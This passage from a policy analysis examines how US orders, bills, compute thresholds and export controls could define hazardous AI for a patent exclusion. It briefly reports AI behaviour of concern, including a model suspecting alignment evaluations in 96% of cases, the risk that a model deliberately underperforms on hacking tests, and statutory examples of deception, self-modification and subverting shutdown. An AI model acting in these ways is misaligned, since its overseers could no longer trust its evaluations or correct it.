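- it had at least "tens of billions" of parameters, another name for weights;
- people could apply it in a wide range of contexts;
- it showed, or somebody could easily modify it to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health.

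The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets; and evading human control by deception.

The order's wording on easy modification covered a model that would regain dangerous knowledge after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The order also applied regardless of any safeguards around the model, so Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, which share one set of weights, would have had the same status.

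Other parts of the definition leave out dangerous systems. The generator in claim B was trained only on molecules, not on broad data, so the definition would not have covered it, however deadly the molecules it proposed. The definition would also have left out any model with only a few billion weights, although developers keep making small models more capable.

Companies could mostly ignore the order's capability wording. Until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions for the reporting duty, the duty applied to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, which a developer can calculate without testing the model.

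### A classified threshold

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates a category called the "covered frontier model" but leaves officials to define it. The order directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and electronic spying agency, sets the threshold on that benchmark at which a model becomes covered, after consulting other officials.

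The order creates only voluntary arrangements for models in this category. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under a further clause, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

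Officials had until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the framework. Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Conner's headline calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so a developer might reasonably doubt how voluntary the arrangement is. The Service also warned of gaps in coverage if large developers stay out, if officials set narrow criteria or if the review is too short to find the risks.

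Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training a model to do well or badly on its tasks, and lets the NSA move the threshold as models improve. But in a patent exclusion, a secret benchmark would leave inventors unable to find out what the law covered. Brueckner won the appeal over the fusion pellet because the judges could compare the evidence of its uses with the words of the statute. An applicant refused because of a classified score would have little basis for an appeal, unless a court agreed to examine the benchmark in secret. The order's benchmark also tests only hacking, so a model that designed pathogens but wrote poor exploits would not be covered.

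### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) in September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill's definition of superintelligence covers any system that surpasses people in cognitive ability and any system capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

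The sponsors had announced a broader version earlier that month. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. A program about as good as a competent office worker at most desk work might meet that standard but not the later one. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes superintelligence more narrowly still, as AI smarter than humans "at all cognitive tasks", and sets its limits on training by computing power.

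Nobody could safely test whether a system can destroy humanity, so the bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to the magazine Reason, it lists six. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate the process of" AI research and development, and another is hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The sponsors' summary also gives subverting shutdown commands as an example of the dangerous capabilities whose removal the new department would supervise.

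Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed any one of the six traits, even inside a company. Individuals would face up to twenty years in prison, and Reason points out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

Reason's main objection is that the list describes models people already use. The sponsors stated in their own press release that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". In November, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests models, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research and development. Lawyers might argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers automating research, without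 that qualifier.

The objection is correct about the text, but the sponsors might not mind. Roll Call quotes Sanders as saying that if AI's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products "even more advanced". Someone who believes that has good reason to cover present models, because a law that required proof of superintelligence would apply only once the dangerous system existed. Casar added that no other industry sets safety limits by its own tolerance for risk, and that the bill would not pause all AI. Cappelletti reports that some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, although it has little chance in the present Congress.

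A broad definition has drawbacks even for people who share the sponsors' fears. The ban on possession might criminalize anyone who had downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it can exploit real software flaws. "Deceiving humans" could cover a poker program that bluffs. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) objects that banning more capable systems would give up medical and scientific advances. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants binding limits on AI, asked for "a more measured approach".

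Prosecutors could choose not to bring a case over the poker program, but if Congress copied the list into a patent exclusion, patent examiners would have to refuse every application that fit its wording.

In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. According to Reason, the current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. Schuett's overly broad wording showed that the term is hard to define.

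### How testers measure capability

The easiest way to test a model is with exam questions, but a model can score well without the knowledge the questions are meant to check, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their biology test. Practical tasks, such as breaking into a real program, are closer to the harmful use itself, but the results depend on how much time the testers allow, which tools they supply and how skilfully they instruct the model. Claude Mythos Preview needed 60 hours to find its attack on the HAWK signature scheme, and a test that ended after an hour would probably have found nothing. A high score on a practical task therefore shows that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers did not draw it out.

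A third kind of test measures what people can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. The tasks together resembled the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. About 5% of the AI group (four people) and 7% of the other group (five people) completed the core set of tasks, and the difference was not significant.

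That result is limited evidence of safety, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

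The trial is close to a direct test of the phrase in Biden's order about "substantially lowering the barrier" for non-experts. Even so, officials could disagree in good faith about whether the results show that mid-2025 models met the definition. Developers had also released better models by the time the results came out.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that tests for such thresholds would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. His doubt seems well founded, because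 nobody knows the correct answers for a weapon that does not exist. Testers have to infer a model's ability from related tasks, and they can do so only after the company has trained it.

Models can also recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. This does not prove that the model behaved differently as a result, but it makes good behaviour in the test poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. That matters for any definition that includes deception or escaping human control. A model that suspected a test of its hacking ability might likewise do worse than it could.

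Anthropic and the institute both had a working model and specialist staff. A patent office would also have to deal with applicants who wanted low scores and could get them by giving the model poor tools or too little time.

### Methods have no test score

A patent applicant does not have to build the invention, so there may be no system to test. A test score also applies only to the system tested, but claim A covers every network trained in the claimed way, from one that sorts flowers to the most capable model in the world.

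A statute could exclude a method if any system made with it might pass the capability threshold. Almost every general training method would then be unpatentable, because a developer with enough money could use it to train a model that passes. If examiners instead considered only the examples in the specification, applicants would describe small systems to avoid the exclusion.

Examiners could miss what a method contributes to capability if they tried to isolate it by comparing two models trained on the same data, one with the method and one without. Claim A would look harmless in that comparison because its method is meant to reach the same performance with less computation. But a developer can use the saved computation for a longer training run and end up with a more capable model.

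The same gap would remain if Congress passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its prohibitions apply to people who develop, possess, fund or deploy a system, so an inventor who worked out a method on paper might not break any of them and could still apply for a patent.

### Possible repairs

**Expected capability.** Examiners could refuse a patent if a skilled person would reasonably expect the method to produce a system above the threshold. US examiners already apply a similar test for obviousness. They ask whether a skilled person would have had a "reasonable expectation of success" in combining earlier ideas, and they answer using publications that existed when the applicant filed. For a small improvement to a known hacking tool, published scores for the older tool might be enough to predict whether the new version would exceed the threshold.

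The test works worst for the most original inventions. Applicants often defend a patent by showing that their results surprised experts, which is evidence that the invention was not obvious. Under this exclusion, the same evidence would help show that nobody could have expected the dangerous capability. A startling new training method would therefore count as non-obvious and escape the exclusion, while a routine improvement might be rejected on both grounds.

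**Tests before grant.** Section 114 of title 35 lets the patent office require an applicant to supply a model "of convenient size", by which Congress meant a physical model that might show whether a machine works. An examiner would learn little from a small AI system, because many abilities appear only in large ones. A full-scale training run could cost more than the patent was worth, and few universities or small companies could pay for it.

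The office would also be asking the applicant to create the dangerous system so it could decide whether to refuse the patent. If the system already existed, as it often would at a large AI company, the office could ask for the company's test results. That would be sensible, but it would penalise companies that test thoroughly and publish what they find.

**Revocation after grant.** The office could instead grant the patent and cancel it once a system built with the method had passed the threshold, so that it would rely on a measurement rather than a forecast. In *Oil States* (2018), the Supreme Court allowed the patent office to cancel patents it had granted by mistake, but left open whether an owner could claim compensation. Congress promised compensation when it revoked atomic weapons patents, and owners of AI patents would ask for it too.

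By the time a patent was revoked, its specification would have been public for years. The owner would have collected royalties, and rivals who had been paying them could then use the method for free, including in more dangerous systems. A company accused of infringement might have an incentive to build a system above the threshold, because doing so would get the patent revoked.

It would also be hard to decide which patents to cancel. A leading model depends on hundreds of techniques, from the transformer to methods of storing numbers efficiently, and there is no clear way to divide the model's score among them. If the patent office cancelled every contributing patent, it would cancel patents on much of modern computing. If it cancelled only the patent on the "main" technique, experts would have to retrain the model without each candidate to find out which mattered, and many techniques work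 only in combination.

### The four claims under a capability test

The table applies the three US definitions to the sample claims. For S. 5493, it uses the precursor list, which is easier to compare with a claim than the definition of superintelligence.

| Claim | Order 14110 | Order 14409 | S. 5493 precursors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: selecting training examples | Depends on the network | Depends on the network's hacking score | Depends on the network |
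| B: generating molecules | Outside, too specialised | Outside, no hacking | Probably inside, weapons design |
| C: finding software flaws | Depends on the language model | Depends on the language model | Probably inside, hacking |
| D: agents doing AI research | Depends on the agents' models | Depends on the agents' hacking score | Inside, automates AI research |

A capability definition is the first test so far that treats claim B the same way with or without its option to reward toxicity, because a user could easily restore the option. The examiner would have some evidence of this capability, since Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reversed a similar program to reward toxicity. But that evidence also applies to ordinary drug-discovery software, so the exclusion would cover much of an industry that nobody wants to discourage.

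The isolated copy in claim C helped the applicant under a purpose test but would help little under a capability test, because a system that finds a flaw in a copy has found it in the original. However, the claim does not specify which language model the system uses, and with a weak one the system might report only trivial flaws. An examiner would have to decide whether any hacking ability is enough for exclusion or whether the statute implies a minimum.

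Claim D is the only one that an examiner could confidently match to the precursor list from its text alone. Its steps amount to automated AI research on any ordinary reading, and no test is needed because the claim itself recites the capability. But the exclusion would also cover even the agents improving a university's spam filter, because the words "to automate" set no minimum for what the research must achieve.

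## Thresholds of training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas tests of capability need a model to test. It is also the closest thing AI has to a measurable material, because large amounts of it require specialised chips, a lot of electricity and a building to house the chips. The European Union, California and New York have all written training compute thresholds into law. Those thresholds apply to particular models, whereas a patent claim describes a method that anyone might use with any amount of compute.

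### Counting the operations

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. The usual estimate for a language model is

> C = 6ND

where C is the training compute, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of training text. To process one token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust each weight takes about four more.

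Suppose a model has 400 billion weights (4×10¹¹) and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens (1.5×10¹³). Then

> C = 6 × (4×10¹¹) × (1.5×10¹³) = 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP.

That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's, which is ten times higher at 10²⁶.

The formula gives only an estimate. Sparse models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so N should include only that fraction. The European Commission (2025) describes a second method in its guidelines on general-purpose models, which is to multiply the number of chips by their running time and their actual speed.

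The two methods can give different results. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports two of the Commission's examples. The first model has 3.8 billion weights and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens using 7.5×10²² FLOP, which matches the formula. The second has a billion weights and took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, a widely used AI processor, for a total of 6.5×10²³ FLOP. By the formula, a model that small would need more than 100 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, far more than developers normally use. The chips were probably also doing work that the formula omits, such as running a larger model for the small one to imitate. A statute would therefore have to specify how to count compute as well as the threshold.

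### Thresholds in law and in proposals

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute this way, based on its capabilities. These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, together with a requirement that the model can generate language or turn text into images or video.

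California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

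The amended RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a covered model, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The New York State Senate's text sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

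The amendment also removed two tests. One required that the computation cost more than $100 million. The other extended the law to models distilled from a larger one if the developer had spent at least $5 million (Mondaq's figure) on the distillation. Without the distillation test, a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers and apparently count only the small model's operations.

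President Biden's revoked order and a short-lived 2025 export control on model weights also used 10²⁶. Proposals for international agreements vary much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which would ban training above a specified amount of compute. The strictest of the four is the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

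| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risk |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety disclosures |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Safety disclosures and incident reports |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | 10²⁴ | Prohibition, with monitoring from 10²² |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Prohibition |
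| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | Prohibition, with licences from 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | Prohibition, with licences from 10²⁵ |

The 400-billion-weight model in the example would be illegal under two of the proposals and would need a licence under the other two. California's law would not cover it. The prohibition thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, while the American and international figures for a worrying amount of plutonium differ by a factor of four. People in the AI debate can all calculate training compute the same way, but nobody has established how much of it makes a model dangerous.

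### Why regulators use it

One advantage of compute thresholds is that they can be applied early. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a developer may estimate training compute in advance for its own budget. Test results are available only after development, and a model's effect on the public can be seen only after release. A developer who knows early that a law will apply can prepare for it, for example by keeping records of the training data.

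A high threshold also affects very few developers. At the speed the chips reached in the Commission's second example, 10²⁶ operations would take about 57 million H100-hours, which would cost more than $100 million at $2 an hour. A university department or a start-up with a new idea would seldom come near that threshold.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that outsiders can detect large training runs and that governments can restrict access to the chips. How easily outsiders can detect a run depends heavily on the threshold. Ten thousand H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about eight months. They would draw about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can usually find a site of that size from its cooling equipment if nobody hides the equipment. A hundred H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in the same time. They would fit in a 12-metre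 container with air-conditioning units like those on many commercial buildings, so the strictest proposed prohibition would be by far the hardest to police.

Patent offices have none of this equipment, but a numerical threshold would still be useful to them. An examiner who found N and D in an application could apply the formula in a minute, without running a model or guessing at anyone's motives.

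### Falling requirements

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. At today's scale, there is no known physical minimum for compute like the minimum amount of plutonium that a bomb needs, regardless of its design.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated that new algorithms made training about 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, which is a tenfold improvement about every 2.9 years. If the same pace continued, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train in December 2026 would need 10²⁵ by late 2029. Over a patent's twenty-year term, the compute needed would fall tenfold about seven times.

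That average is not a reliable long-term guide. Most of the gain came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, and the benefit of that change grew with the size of the training run. Small models improved much more slowly. Future progress could stall, but METR's finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's own development suggests it could also accelerate.

Ansari cites an estimate that the compute for frontier models has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The previous summer, Bertuzzi (2025) had reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model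 threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude the opposite, that the threshold must fall over time to keep covering the same dangerous capabilities. Both sides can be right because their thresholds serve different purposes. A threshold meant to identify the few most advanced models has to rise with the industry, while one meant to identify every model that could help with a pathogen has to fall as algorithms improve. A patent exclusion for hazardous techniques would serve the second purpose, so its threshold would eventually cover the ordinary training runs of small companies.

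Even now, a small amount of computation can change the knowledge in a finished model. By the formula, the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built without dangerous biology each took about 2.3×10²² FLOP to train, which is below even the EU's 10²³. Their attempt to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning took about 1.2×10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/1,800 as much. Under the EU guidelines, somebody who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Restoring dangerous knowledge could take hundreds of times less compute than that threshold.

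### Computation after training

Running a finished model (inference) takes about 2N operations per token, a third of what training takes. Since training takes 6ND operations in total, inference has used as much computation as training once the model has processed 3D tokens, which is 45 trillion for the model in the example. A popular service might process that many, but no single user would.

A user can still get better results by using more compute at inference. A model can reason for longer, or make a thousand attempts at a problem and keep the one that works. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative and were not measured. The second model's training compute would be a hundredth of California's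 threshold. Ansari found that the EU's threshold, Biden's order and Britain's voluntary code all left out inference.

This substitution makes each answer more expensive, so a company with a billion customers would usually rather pay for more training. Someone who needs only one answer has an incentive to pay for more inference instead. Claude Mythos Preview found its attack on HAWK for about $100,000. If all of that had been spent on renting H100s at $2 an hour, it would have bought roughly 9×10²² operations, less than a thousandth of California's threshold. A law could also count inference, but a model's total would then keep rising as long as people used it, and nobody would know the total in advance.

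### Who does the counting

Regulators mostly rely on the developer's own figure for training compute. Ansari's study of hardware found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check it. H100 chips contain counters that record operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's firmware might tamper with them. Tamper-resistant meters could take up to four years to develop and another four to come into wide use.

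Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them. They cite a local law in New York on automated hiring tools, which left that decision to employers, and very few reported anything. Cloud companies' billing records offer a partial check, since customers pay by the hour, but a developer that uses its own chips has no such bill.

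Applying a compute threshold would be even harder for the patent office, because an inventor who hasn't trained a model has no figure to report. A developer who reports 9×10²⁵ FLOP is at least describing a run that took place, and a whistleblower or an electricity bill might show that the figure is wrong.

### Claims without a scale

Claim A does not specify the size of its training set or network, so a student can perform its three steps on a laptop with 10¹⁵ operations, and a leading company can perform them with 10²⁶. Applying a compute threshold to the claim would require choosing one of these runs to represent the rest, which is also the difficulty with applying a capability test to methods. The applicant's own experiment would be an especially poor choice because it is often small, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that a small experiment can greatly understate what a method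 will do at full scale.

Techniques that save computation are worse, because they bring powerful models under the threshold. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-weight model uses claim A's method:

1. A small model with 4 billion weights scores all 15 trillion tokens. Reading them costs 2 × (4×10⁹) × (1.5×10¹³) = 1.2×10²³ FLOP.
2. The developer discards four-fifths of the text, which leaves 3 trillion tokens.
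3. Training on the rest costs 6 × (4×10¹¹) × (3×10¹²) = 7.2×10²⁴ FLOP.

Total training compute falls from 3.6×10²⁵ to about 7.3×10²⁴ floating-point operations. If the method works as claimed, the model performs just as well but no longer triggers the EU's presumption. Regulators could still classify it by testing it. But an exclusion limited to large training runs would not cover claim A, even though methods like it make the threshold obsolete. A nuclear equivalent would be a way to make a bomb from much less uranium, which no legislature would want to exempt because the amounts were small.

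### A bar on claims that state a scale

Congress could avoid choosing a representative training run by excluding only claims that specify a large one. For example, a claim might include the words "wherein the training uses more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations". An examiner could easily tell whether the exclusion applies by reading the claim.

Excluding only claims that specify training runs above 10²⁶ operations would achieve almost nothing, because the applicant could delete the threshold from the claim. The patent office would then grant a broader claim that covered runs of every size, including the dangerous ones above 10²⁶ and many harmless ones.

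The bar would work only where the applicant had to state a scale in the claim to get the patent. For example, somebody might discover that a known method, useless in small models, becomes valuable above a certain size. Without the size, the claim would describe the old method and fail for lack of novelty. Claims for keeping tens of thousands of chips working together might also state a scale, but probably as a number of processors. Total compute can't be calculated from that number without a running time, and the same invention could also be used for weather forecasting.

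### Withholding rights above a threshold

A compute threshold would be more useful in a rule modelled on section 151(b) of the Atomic Energy Act. Such a rule could let the patent stand but deny rights "to the extent that" somebody uses the invention in a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A lawsuit would concern an actual run, and the court could order the company to produce its chip-hour records and electricity bills. The court would not have to divide the run between harmless and harmful uses, a problem that makes the same wording unworkable for cyberattacks.

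However, the threshold could encourage companies to train larger models. A company would owe royalties on claim A for a training run of 9×10²⁵ FLOP, but nothing for a run of 1.1×10²⁶ FLOP. The extra computation would cost about $23 million at the earlier prices, so the company would save money by training the larger model if the royalties exceeded that amount.

Inventors would lose their richest licensees, which might discourage some work on methods that matter only at the largest scale. But the companies that train the largest models also invent many of these methods, and they can keep the methods secret and profit from the models instead.

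### The four claims under a compute threshold

None of the four sample claims specifies an amount of computation, so a bar on claims that specify one would not exclude any of them. A compute threshold suits the four claims poorly, for different reasons.

Claim A covers training runs above and below any compute threshold, and its purpose is to reduce the compute they use. Claim B almost certainly uses too little compute to reach the general thresholds, because a generator that handles only molecules needs far less training than a general language model. It also would not count as general-purpose in the EU, because it produces neither language nor pictures. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A legislature could do the same for chemistry, but the threshold would have to be so low that it covered much of the drug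 industry's ordinary software.

Claim C involves no training. The system takes a language model that someone else has trained and uses its own computation to propose inputs and test them. Its operator could make it more dangerous by running it for a month instead of an hour, without increasing the model's training compute.

Claim D does involve training, spread across many separate experiments. A thousand runs of 10²³ FLOP each would total 10²⁶ FLOP. But New York's definition counts a model's original training and later changes to it, which on an ordinary reading leaves out experiments that the agents tried and abandoned. Each run could stay far below the threshold while the agents searched for a method that let the next model do more with less compute.

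## Lists of AI techniques in export control

An enumerated-technique definition lists the methods it covers by name or technical description. It can cover claim A whether a student or a leading company uses the method, so it avoids the scale problem that makes a compute threshold fail. The US government has tried to write such definitions for its export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad. Its first list, in 2018, covered most of the field of AI. Only one narrow entry followed, in 2020, and it has apparently lapsed.

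### The 2018 notice

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018. Under Section 1758, the government must identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and the Commerce Department must control their export. Officials from several agencies choose the technologies, and must consider how far other countries have developed each one, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad. The department must at least require a licence to export any chosen technology to countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

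The Act left open what makes a technology "emerging". In November 2018 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most US export controls on dual-use goods, asked the public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) set out fourteen categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. The AI category had eleven entries of quite different kinds:

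- methods: neural networks and deep learning, evolutionary and genetic computation, reinforcement learning, expert systems, and planning;
- tasks: computer vision, speech and audio processing, natural language processing, and the manipulation of audio and video;
- equipment and services: AI chipsets and AI cloud technologies.

The bureau's examples included machine translation, scheduling and game playing, so a program that draws up a school timetable would fit the list. Several entries were also not new. In the 1980s, companies were already using expert systems, which reason from rules supplied by human specialists.

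The bureau called the categories "representative" and did not propose to control everything in them. It wanted to find specific technologies among them that it could control without harming American research and industry. It also said it did not want to control "fundamental research", which roughly means research that scientists ordinarily publish.

The Bureau of Industry and Security moved the deadline for replies from December 2018 to January 2019 because so many people wanted more time. Technology companies, trade associations and universities objected mainly to the breadth of the categories, which included ordinary commercial products. They pointed out that much of the technology was open-source or sold by foreign suppliers, so if the United States alone imposed a control, American firms would lose customers and adversaries could still get the technology. Universities also worried that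 a broad entry might require licences for foreign graduate students, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export.

The objection about foreign suppliers matters less for a patent exclusion than for export controls, because a company refused a patent can still sell its product. But a patent exclusion has no licensing stage at which an official can let harmless cases through, so the objection about breadth matters more.

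The bureau never settled on a definition of "emerging". In 2022 it gave up sorting technologies into emerging and foundational ones and began calling them all "section 1758 technologies".

### One kind of image software

The first AI control to come out of this process took effect on 6 January 2020, under the control number 0D521. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covers software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network to analyse geospatial imagery, meaning pictures of the Earth's surface. (A convolutional network finds patterns by passing small filters across an image.) The entry applies only to software "having all of the following" features:

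1. It "provides a graphical user interface" in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to make positive and negative samples.
2. It adjusts the positive samples by "scale, color, and rotational normalization", so that they differ less from one another.
3. It trains the network on both kinds of sample to detect the object.
4. It finds the object in new imagery by "matching the rotational pattern" of the samples.

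An intelligence analyst could use such a program to mark a few dozen missile launchers, mark some lorries to be ignored, and then search thousands of satellite pictures for more launchers. Rotation matters because a vehicle seen from above may point in any direction.

The bureau justified the control by saying that the software might provide "a significant military or intelligence advantage", but it did not explain each limit. The limits fairly clearly exclude phone cameras, medical scanners and the general-purpose programming libraries that most AI developers use, which answers the main complaint about the 2018 list. The bureau also had good reason to word the entry carefully, because exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, and a loosely worded entry would have delayed sales to Britain and Japan.

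The same limits make the entry easy to avoid. A developer can train the network on many randomly rotated copies of each sample, a common technique, instead of turning every sample to a standard angle. The resulting program recognises vehicles at any angle and arguably has neither the second feature nor the fourth. The entry was also soon out of date. In October 2020, nine months after it took effect, Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, which classifies images without a convolutional network. Software that trained a vision transformer to find missile launchers would fall outside the entry.

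0D521 belonged to a temporary class that the bureau created in 2012 to control items before they had a permanent entry. An item stays in the class for one year. The bureau can extend that twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed the control to its international partners. The government had proposed this control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. The bureau therefore extended the control a second time, to 6 January 2023. Any further extension required a published notice and a senior official's finding that it served national security or foreign policy.

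No such notice seems to have followed. As of June 2026, the entry still appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* with the date January 2023, and the table had last been amended in January 2022. The table also still included an epoxy whose date passed in 2016. Under the rules of the temporary class, the software would by now have moved to the residual category for unlisted items, which exporters can send to most customers without a licence.

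The other countries did not act in time because of the pandemic, but that does not explain why the bureau let the control lapse. The bureau may have concluded that the software was no longer unusual.

### Closed model weights

In January 2025 the government tried to control model weights instead of a technique. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091 for the weights of "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not release their weights, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That was about twice the training compute of the most advanced models at the time, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Because the entry named no method, a developer could not avoid it by replacing the transformer with another architecture.

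ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a licence requirement for sending such weights anywhere in the world. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a law firm's alert, describes an exception for recipients headquartered in allied and partner countries. A wider exemption covered any "published" model, meaning one available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The bureau also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one.

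*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that such exemptions made the control largely symbolic. A company needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them online. The exemption had a practical rationale, since officials cannot recall downloaded weights. But it also meant that a closed model stayed controlled only while it kept its lead over open ones. If that lead is four to seven months, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated, a closed model would typically lose its controlled status within a year.

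The threshold also fitted the bureau's own reasons poorly. One danger the bureau described was that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences might help non-experts make weapons. Such a specialised model, like the generator in claim B, would need far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

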